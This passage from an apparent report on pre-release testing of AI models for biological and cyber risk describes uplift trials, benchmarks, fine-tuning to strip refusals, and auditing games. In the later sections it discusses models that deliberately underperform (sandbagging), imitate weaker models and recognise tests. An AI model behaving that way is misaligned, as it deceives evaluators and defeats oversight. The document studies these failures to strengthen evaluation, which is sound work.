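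Anthropic found a larger effect in 2025. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times the internet-only group's score. Anthropic regarded a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant added risk. The averages for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of error of 13 points, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. But the measured ratio could not have reached 5 however much the model helped, because the maximum score of 100 percent was only four times the internet-only group's 25 percent. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold.

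Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study on an unreleased model, with 527 usable results across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 90 planned with only a search engine. Of those 90, 45 revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones came from people with the model. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of the biology cases, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

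Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model passed a retest. For an open-weight release, the earlier result is the relevant one, because users could remove both safeguards once the weights were published.

Other researchers have asked novices to solve problems instead of writing plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done at a computer. Models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, above the virologists' average of 22.1 percent. Under the cut-off described earlier, evaluators who saw such a result could no longer rule out that the models had removed the bottleneck.

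The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned 77 to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

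The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. People with models did better at keeping cells alive, and those who succeeded needed fewer attempts. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended regularly.

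| What novices had to do | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the acquisition of a biological weapon (average score, Claude Opus 4) | 25% | 63% |
| Answer the Virology Capabilities Test (average score) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Keep human cells alive (share who succeeded) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Complete all three core laboratory tasks (share who succeeded) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Differences between models cannot fully explain this pattern, because the models available in the laboratory included Claude Opus 4, which more than doubled the planning score, and o3, which had outscored most virologists.

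### Why high scores and small effects can coexist

Experts write the test questions and include the relevant details, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it usefully and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with access to models first requested materials sooner than those without, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

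Some of the necessary skills are also hard to put into words, such as handling cells without contaminating them or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training with them, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture. However, the participants who used models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

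Help with one task may also make little difference to whether people complete them all. People with models were about 1.24 times as likely to succeed at the cell task. If models had helped only with that task, and success at each task did not depend on the others, the share of people completing all three would have risen from 6.6 percent to about 8.2 percent, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77.

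The trial could easily have missed a much larger effect than that. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent. A developer that treated a non-significant result as clearance would have cleared a model with that effect 64 percent of the time.

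After seeing the results, the researchers chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and people with AI models had a higher completion rate than people without them on 21 of those steps.

People who doubt that current models are dangerous can point out that the models outscored virologists on a benchmark but did not help participants in the trial produce more viruses. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because an attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overstate how much models help with physical laboratory work.

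People who are more worried can reply that an attacker might train for longer than four hours, work for longer than eight weeks or build better tools around the model. They can also point to the 21 steps, since someone who gets further through a procedure may eventually finish it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for lightly trained novices using the models of mid-2025. It cannot distinguish between no effect and a doubling, and the frameworks do not specify whether a doubling would be "meaningful". It also provides little evidence about a model from late 2026, because participants began with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had a model that met its Critical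 threshold for cybersecurity by September 2026, and by November it was testing whether GPT-6.2 could run simulated laboratory work by itself.

### How well experts fill the gap

Where direct evidence is missing, developers rely on expert judgement to decide what a test score implies. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that allows a partial check of such judgement. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if a model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

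Most of the experts did not expect any model to reach that milestone before 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by the time the institute published the survey in July 2025.

Experts made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, overestimating both how well novices would do without models and how much models would help them. In a companion study to the Active Site trial, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 percent of novices without models and 27 percent of those with them would complete the three core tasks. In the trial, 6.6 percent of those without models and 5.2 percent of those with them did.

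These two errors make it risky to rely on experts to judge how a test score relates to real danger. The experts surveyed forecast a fivefold increase in risk if a model achieved a certain test result, so they assumed that such a model would help attackers in practice. The laboratory trial, which included o3, suggests that this link is weaker than they thought, at least for novices. But the experts also expected models to achieve that result years later than they did, so a developer can't assume that experts always overstate the danger. It should ask experts for numerical forecasts before each trial and record how accurate they are.

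### How a valid test stops working

Even a properly validated test can stop reflecting real ability. One cause is saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. If two models score 97 and 98 percent, one might still be far more capable, because the test contains nothing hard enough to show the difference. A relative assessment, which compares a new model with the last one, then has little value because similar scores no longer imply similar danger.

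One criterion that Gupta and colleagues used was saturated from the start. To meet it, the model had to give scientific or technical instruction at least once in more than 70 percent of cases. It did so in 96 to 98 percent of cases for all four kinds of weapon, although only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Their criterion for expert-level instruction had a similar problem. The model needed expert ratings in 10 percent of cases and got them in 19 to 69 percent, which exceeded the cut-off for every kind of weapon.

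A test can stop being useful for a release decision well before scores approach 100 percent. Once every new model exceeds the cut-off, developers can't use the test to clear any of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, o3 earned less than half of the marks, but it scored so far above the expert average that a cut-off set at that average could no longer help developers clear o3 or a stronger successor.

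Contamination occurs when test questions and answers end up in a model's training data, so that the model can repeat an answer it could not have worked out. This raises the score without raising the ability, so when only one model is being assessed, the likely result is a false alarm. In a relative assessment, contamination can also cause a false clearance. Suppose an older model scored 70 percent partly because it had memorised answers, and a new model that has never seen them scores 65 percent by working them out. The new model looks weaker although it is more capable.

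Developers can search the training data for test questions, ask the same question in different words, and replace tests that have become too easy. They can also keep questions private, but a model may still have learned an answer that came from a published paper.

### The tests of late 2026

The newest biology tests try to avoid both problems. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of three tests that OpenAI used on GPT-6.2 in November. For one of them, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. But with only 21 results, a model that was right 70 percent of the time in the long run could easily score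 anywhere from 50 to 90 percent if OpenAI simply counted right and wrong answers.

EUREKA-Bench requires the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be. It measures how accurately each method predicts results the model has not seen, and grades novelty separately. A test like this should saturate more slowly than a list of questions, because new methods can keep improving on earlier ones. In the third test, by Sequitur Research, the model must modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its own results.

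These tests also measure something different from the older ones. A model that can invent research methods or run a laboratory workflow might help a trained biologist, or eventually work without one. These abilities are closer to OpenAI's higher "Critical" threshold, which covers models that help experts develop highly dangerous new agents or that can make a biological threat without human intervention. Scores on these tests would not show how much a novice gains from the model, and even a low score would not rule out a gain.

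Replacing a test also means validating the new one, and OpenAI describes all three as exploratory. A developer can reduce the work by running each new test on older models as well. Claude Opus 4 and o3 are especially useful because they were among the models in the Active Site laboratory trial. If GPT-6.2 scored about the same as they did on a new test, the trial would offer some guide to its effect on novices. If it scored far higher, it would be outside the range the trial covered.

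## Measure the most the model can do

Even a valid test measures only what a model did with particular prompts, tools, computing time and training. Someone who changes these may get more out of the same model, so a test score is a lower bound on its ability, and better elicitation raises that bound.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into a test of French vocabulary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. This definition suits a hosted model but is too narrow for published weights,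 because people could bring out other abilities by training the model further.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish a cybersecurity benchmark on it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the cybersecurity or biology tasks. An evaluator who counted refusals as failures would have ranked Claude far below GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.2 was a few months behind.

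After a model is published, other people can modify it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that modified versions of a model that passed its tests might have failed them, and that no mechanism ensures anyone tests these versions before use. A developer therefore has to estimate the most dangerous version that a capable attacker could make. The direct way is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model further, as an attacker would, before deciding whether to release it.

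### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI published the first such test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a retrained version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

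They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. This attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers used two kinds of fine-tuning. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0 percent while preserving its general ability. They then trained it for skill, either on specialist biology tasks with a web browser or on hacking exercises. Both relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

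OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold. For biology, it used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Task | Expert mark | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
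| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | One point higher | About equal to the best |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 biologists | Lower | Clearly higher |

The released version of gpt-oss scored 0 on the Gryphon test because it refused every question. After retraining, it passed the expert mark. On ProtocolQA, it scored below the experts even with extra training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

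Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a system to find hidden text, and tested it on separate, professional-level ones. Its scores on the professional set rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed every time unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and training on hacking puzzles did little to fix them.

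OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, which contributed to its decision to publish. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High also depended on o3 having been below it. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had outscored experts on three of OpenAI's four biology evaluations, all but ProtocolQA. o3 also scored below experts on TroubleshootingBench. The case that o3, and therefore gpt-oss, was below High thus relied heavily on tests of finding faults in protocols. The Active Site trial gives that case some support, since novices with access to o3 and other models were no more likely to complete all three core tasks than novices without access.

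OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the seven about elicitation but only two of the six about additional tests. METR also asked what results would put a model at High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders could not check how close gpt-oss had come. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and a nondisclosure agreement gave it approval over METR's published account.

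Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have measured the most the model can do. Their training datasets were small and left out skills such as finding unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some scores had margins of error of several points. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had.

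The Next Web reported that by 2026 GLM-5.2 was only months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and cybersecurity, so a developer can't assume that today's open-weight models would fail where gpt-oss did.

### How much refusals conceal

A developer can get a rough idea of how much capability a model's refusals hide without a seven-figure budget. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. A model that answers 85 percent of the questions correctly scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5 percent of dangerous requests, and about 0.81 if it complies with 95 percent.

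They applied this to versions of Meta's Llama 3 with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests, but modified versions complied with up to 95 percent. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55 percent for the smallest model to 85 percent for the largest, and the modifications barely changed it. The gap in estimated danger between the original and modified versions therefore grew with size. Tests of the original models did not show this growth, because their estimated danger stayed roughly constant.

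The product is a crude measure. It assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and guessing alone would score 25 percent on a four-option test. It also measures only the ability that refusals had masked, whereas OpenAI also tried to add skill in its attack.

Some experts, including the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, doubt that attackers can reliably remove refusals from the largest models without damaging them. Dombrowski and colleagues found that one method lowered the quality of harmless answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the loss shrank as models grew. Another method caused little loss, though they could not try it on the largest models. OpenAI also kept gpt-oss's general ability intact when it removed refusals, but it had more expertise than most attackers. A developer shouldn't count on attackers being clumsy, because one competent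 person can share a working version with the rest.

A 2026 RAND study found that open-weight models were comparable in capability to frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. Steph Guerra, who led the study, said many capable actors could do this. She cautioned that information is only one small step towards an attack, which would still require materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent. The study is therefore stronger evidence that testers should remove refusals than that any of these models had crossed a threshold.

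Few developers seem to measure the most their models can do. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Knowledge that survives filtering

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering training data is a promising defence for language models. Even a developer that does this still has to test whether the dangerous knowledge is missing and how easily an attacker could put it back.

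Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe such a test, BioRiskEval, for models trained on DNA and protein sequences instead of text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left out data on viruses that infect humans. Researchers from Princeton, Scale AI and other organisations then trained a version of Evo 2 on related viruses. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end chip, the model could predict sequences of the excluded type of virus about as well as it predicted ordinary sequences from its original training.

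Evo 2 had some of this knowledge all along, even though its developers had filtered its training data. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple statistical formula that makes predictions from a model's internal activity. The probe predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. Testing only Evo 2's ordinary output would not have revealed this.

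The recovered ability was still weak. The model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus correlated with the truth at only about 0.2, where 1 is perfect, and Wei and colleagues consider that far too low for reliable misuse. They tested predictions of disease severity only for influenza A. The experiment shows that filtering can be undone easily in one kind of model, but not that a chatbot with filtered training data would regain practical laboratory skill as easily. However, filtering gpt-oss's training data also failed, which is discouraging for language models. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data, yet with refusals removed the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction.

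### Planting a hidden ability

When testers fail to find an ability, they need to know how often they would have found it if it were there. One way to learn this is to hide a known ability in a model and see whether the testers recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this purpose. They trained a strong model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Testers without the password saw only the weak answers, while the experimenters could use the password to measure the model's true ability. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion.

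The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability through further training. A single good example was often enough to recover most of it on tasks that required long answers, and 512 examples did little better than four. Multiple-choice tasks needed a few hundred. Training on one recognisable group of problems could also restore performance on others, and unlocking one ability sometimes unlocked others hidden behind different passwords.

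Models trained on example answers that were often wrong did not regain their full ability, however many examples they saw. If the testers could at least recognise good answers, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability, as long as the initial examples were not too weak. Both methods could therefore fail when the model's ability exceeds that of any available expert, because nobody could supply good examples or reliably grade the model's attempts.

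A developer can use the same approach to test how much hidden capability its own team can recover. Suppose a model scores 60 on a harmless laboratory test with the password and 20 without it. If testers who lack the password raise the score to 50, they have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden points, or 75 percent. The developer could repeat this with different models and tasks to estimate how much the team usually misses, and use that estimate to help set its margin.

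### An audit that the testers lost

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder version with the research organisation FAR.AI and a researcher from Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other team had to identify those two, and could compare the five models with a small model it knew to be harmless.

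In the first round, the testers could read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two hiding its ability. In the second round, they could also train the models. After another 80 person-hours, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

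| Method | Cedar, which hid many abilities | Oak, which hid its hacking ability | Models that hid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | Found nothing suspicious | Raised some suspicion | Often looked suspicious |
| Changing prompts | Little improvement | Improved by 8 points | Often improved as much or more |
| Probing internal activity for deception | Gave a clear signal, which the testers distrusted | Failed | Gave false alarms for some habits of speech |
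| Training on one correct answer | Recovered the hidden ability | Recovered it, but only after the contest | Sometimes improved by about 10 points |

Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so it made the kinds of mistakes that such a model would naturally make. In a practice contest with simpler models, the testers caught one of the two that hid abilities and wrongly accused none of the others, but the methods that exposed careless deception there failed against Cedar's better imitation.

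Training on a single correct answer from the test would have shown that both models were hiding skills. The testers ran out of time to try this on hacking tasks, so they missed Oak. Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on other tasks exposed Cedar but would not have worked on a model like Oak that hid only one skill. Training the models not to refuse revealed no hidden skills because neither model was refusing.

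Taylor and colleagues treat the improvements in harmless models as a problem because testers could mistake them for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. That confusion matters less when deciding whether to release a model. If one example raises a model's score by 10 points, an attacker with the weights can get the same increase, whether or not the model was sandbagging. The developer needs to know how high the score can go, and can often decide without knowing why it was low.

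Training can also raise a score without revealing any useful ability. Models in the audit learned to beat a predictable opponent at noughts and crosses by repeating the moves in their one example. Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but its password had raised it by only 13. Testers can guard against such false alarms by giving a retrained model new tasks that it cannot solve by copying.

Two recoveries are also too few to establish a reliable success rate. A method that recovers two hidden abilities out of two could still have a failure rate as high as 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The developer would need 59 recoveries in a row to show that the failure rate was below 5 percent, and that result would still apply only to abilities hidden in a similar way. The audited models had learned a simple rule from their makers. A model that reasons about how to evade testers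 might resist training better, or it might reveal the evasion in its reasoning.

### Why a model might underperform

A model can underperform on a test without any plan to deceive. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer may try to erase a dangerous ability and succeed only in hiding it. Training a model to stop openly refusing may also lead it to give deliberately weak answers instead. A dishonest developer could hide an ability to pass an outside test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. In any of these cases, a model with open weights could pass the test, and somebody could later recover the ability by training it for an ordinary task.

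A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to check whether models' internal activity differed between paired prompts, one resembling normal use and the other containing subtle signs of a test. The difference grew with model size according to a power law, meaning that each doubling of size multiplied it by about the same factor. Larger models should therefore be better at recognising tests, so a larger successor may recognise a test that an older model did not.

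A probe can detect that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not whether it scores lower as a result. To find out, evaluators have to vary how much a task looks like a test while keeping its difficulty the same. If the score rises when the task looks more like ordinary use, the original result was probably too low. If it doesn't, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

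Sandbagging and test recognition usually make a model look less capable than it is, because it hides an ability or becomes more cautious, so evaluators may clear a model that has crossed the threshold. At present, evaluators can often catch crude underperformance by reading a model's answers, but they cannot reliably catch a model that imitates a weaker one, so a transcript with no signs of sandbagging is poor evidence that the model is hiding nothing. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tested tasks before relying on the scores. This also matters for a developer that plans to publish a model's weights, because attackers will be able to train the model too.

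### Gains after release

A developer also has to decide how much margin to leave for better tools and methods after a release. The experiments above give some idea of how much a model's performance can improve with extra effort.

| What the researchers added | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of refusals and biology training for gpt-oss | Gryphon Free Response | From 0 to above 20% |
| Hacking practice for gpt-oss | Professional hacking challenges | Slight, within the margin of error |
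| Other methods for gpt-oss | Hacking challenges | At most 4 points |
| Majority vote among several answers | Two biology tests | None |
| One correct answer, for a model that hid nothing | Difficult science questions | 10 points |
| One correct answer, for a model that hid its ability | Hacking challenges | About 35 points |

The largest gains came where refusals or a deliberate lock were suppressing an ability. Once testers remove those, further gains may be small, especially if the model fails because it lacks general skill. No single allowance therefore suits every model and test. Adding 5 points to every score would be far too little for a model that still refuses, but might be enough for gpt-oss on hacking puzzles.

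These experiments measured the effect of weeks of extra effort, so they leave out advances in the years after a release that could raise scores further. Wallace and colleagues cite work in which better software for dividing tasks among several copies of a model improved performance at hacking. Newer models can also supply better training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues found that the quality of examples limited how much ability they could recover, so an attacker two years from now may succeed where the developer failed. Training on another model's examples doesn't always help, though. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful attempts by an early version of o3 and saw no improvement in cybersecurity.

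Cheaper computing also lets attackers make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of solving a challenge at least once in k attempts as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^a),

where p is the chance of success on one attempt and a is a number that reflects how much the attempts resemble one another. If a is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means that a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. With an invented p of 20 percent, an attacker would need seven attempts for a 75 percent chance of success if a is 1, but 39 if a is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges. An attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws might be able to afford that many. One attacking a live system would probably be noticed first.

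A developer can get a better estimate by retesting older models. It could take an open-weight model from 18 months ago, apply today's tools and training methods, and compare the result with the best score anyone could get at the time. If the score has risen from 30 to 45, better methods have added 15 points in 18 months. Several such comparisons, preferably with models that were just below the threshold, would give the developer a basis for its allowance. It should run them on the tests it will use for the release, because progress on hacking puzzles may be a poor guide to progress on laboratory work.

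### Whether testing can establish an upper limit

Some researchers argue that testing can never establish the most a model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues explain that one successful prompt proves a model has an ability, but after any number of failures, a prompt that nobody has tried might still work. Once the weights are published, people can also try any way of retraining the model, connecting it to tools or combining it with other models.

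Attackers have limited money, time and skill, so a developer does not need to rule out an ability that would take a billion dollars to bring out. If the developer's own team has better expertise than a plausible attacker, spends more than the attacker could and still can't bring out an ability, the attacker will probably fail too. OpenAI's seven-figure budget exceeds what most criminals could spend on retraining a model, and Wallace and colleagues note that even assembling their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have.

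But the developer's team is competing with everyone who downloads the model, not just one attacker. If 1,000 hobbyists each spend 5,000 dollars modifying it, together they spend 5 million dollars. Much of that effort will be duplicated or wasted, but the best version can spread to people who couldn't have made it themselves. The most capable modifier may also have no harmful intent. METR mentions a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the improved weights, a case that OpenAI placed outside its study's scope. A developer that plans for a typical criminal's budget may therefore underestimate how much will be spent on modifying the model.

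The skill an attacker needs also falls over time. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if an AI agent can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, the main remaining obstacle is cost. An attacker might use one model to modify another.

These objections rule out an absolute upper limit, but a developer can still reasonably set a conditional one. It might conclude, for example, that nobody spending less than $10 million with methods known today is likely to raise the model's score above 40. Evidence for this would include a large attempt by its own team to raise the score, scores that stopped rising as the team did more, and a good record of recovering planted abilities. Scores that level off are weaker evidence if the team tried only one approach, since another might still work. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tools for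 testing how models withstand modification, deals with part of this problem by trying each attack at many settings. *TamperTest* tracks a model throughout its retraining, which could reveal a dangerous version that testers would miss by testing only at the start and end.

If testers measure 50 versions of a model and report the highest score, part of that score will probably be luck. They should choose the best version using one set of questions and measure it again on another.

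Testing a model by tampering with it is also expensive. Casper and colleagues describe the computing costs as a particular obstacle to evaluating models at scale, and small developers may be unable to afford a convincing attack on their own largest model. Such a developer can't assume the attack would have failed, but it can host the model instead of releasing it, or pay for outside help.

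## State the uncertainty and set a margin

Even after thorough elicitation, a test score is only an estimate of what a model can do. A developer therefore has to work out how far off the score could be, and clear a model for release only if an error of that size would still leave it below the threshold.

Random error varies from one measurement to the next. A short test may happen to contain questions that suit the model, and a model that solves a problem on one run may fail on the next. Adding questions reduces this error. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, and adding questions does not reduce it. If evaluators gave the model poor tools, its score will be too low however often they repeat the test. If the test leaves out a skill that attackers need, a longer version will leave it out too.

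### A worked example

Suppose a developer takes a score of 50 percent on a 100-question test to mark the threshold, and its model scores 40 percent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The model's true score is the share it would get right from an endless supply of similar questions. A common formula for the highest plausible true score is

s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s)/n),

where s is the measured score and n is the number of questions. The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95 percent upper bound, which means that a developer who uses the formula on many tests will get a bound below the true score about 5 percent of the time. Here the square root is about 0.049, so the bound is about 48 percent. If random error were the only problem, the model would clear.

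If the developer's experience with older models suggests that better elicitation could add 10 points, the bound rises to 58 percent and the model does not clear. With the same allowances, the highest score that clears is 32 percent, which gives a bound of 49.7 percent, while a score of 33 percent would give 50.7. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation would put the limit at 31.) The margin is therefore 18 points, about 8 for random error and 10 for elicitation.

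| Questions on the test | Upper bound for a score of 40% | Bound with 10 points for elicitation | Highest score that clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | 66% | 24% |
| 100 | 48% | 58% | 32% |
| 400 | 44% | 54% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 51% | 39% |

Making the test longer, by any amount, cannot clear a model that scores 40 percent, because the elicitation allowance alone brings the figure to 50 percent. The developer would have to work more on elicitation, which might justify a smaller allowance or raise the score.

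The 50 percent mark is also an estimate. If evidence from trials with people suggests that models could become dangerous at 45 percent, the developer should use 45, and the highest passing score on a 100-question test falls to 27 percent.

Adding the allowances together assumes that both errors are at their worst at once. A developer with many past cases can be more exact. Suppose better elicitation raised the scores of older models by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points. The developer would first raise the score from 40 to 46, then combine the two sources of spread as √(4.9² + 3²), or about 5.7 points. The upper bound would be about 55 percent instead of 58, and the highest score that clears would be 34 percent. With only three or four past cases, the developer would know too little about the spread to do this well, and the simpler, more cautious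 sum would be better.

### Related questions and repeated failures

The formula treats each question as a separate piece of evidence. Test writers often produce several questions about the same laboratory protocol or piece of software, and a model that understands one will probably get the others right too. If the questions come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between answers within a group, the test is worth only

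n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. With 100 questions in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 33. The upper bound for a score of 40 percent rises from 48 to 54 percent, so the model would fail to clear even without an allowance for elicitation.

Repeating the same questions has a similar limit. If the model has a 40 percent chance of solving each of 100 questions, running the test ten times reduces the allowance for random error from 8 points to about 2.5. But if it always solves the same 40 questions and never the other 60, more runs add no information, and only new questions can show whether the original 100 were typical.

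Evaluators sometimes report that a model never succeeded at a task. If it made 60 independent attempts and failed them all, its true success rate could still be about 5 percent, since a model with that rate would fail 60 times in a row about one time in twenty. At that rate, an attacker who could keep trying would have about an even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts.

The result is weaker still if the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model either can or cannot do each task. Evaluators then have only six observations, and the model might be able to do up to 39 percent of such tasks. OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss failed in all five of the simulated computer networks it attacked without hints. If those five were a random sample, the model might succeed in up to 45 percent of similar networks.

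### The guard band

Industrial inspectors have long had to use imperfect instruments to decide whether a product meets a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012) reproduces the standard guide to this problem, JCGM 106:2012. It distinguishes the tolerance limit, the highest true value a product may have, from the acceptance limit, the highest measured value an inspector will accept.

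One of its examples is a rule that waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. A sample that measures just under 10 has almost a 50 percent chance of breaking the rule. Inspectors can lower the risk of accepting a sample that breaks it by accepting only those that measure, say, 9 or less. The interval between 9 and 10 is called a guard band.

A common choice is a guard band of twice the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the values the true quantity might have. If those values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), a sample exactly at the acceptance limit has a 2.3 percent chance of breaking the rule, and samples further inside the limit have a lower chance.

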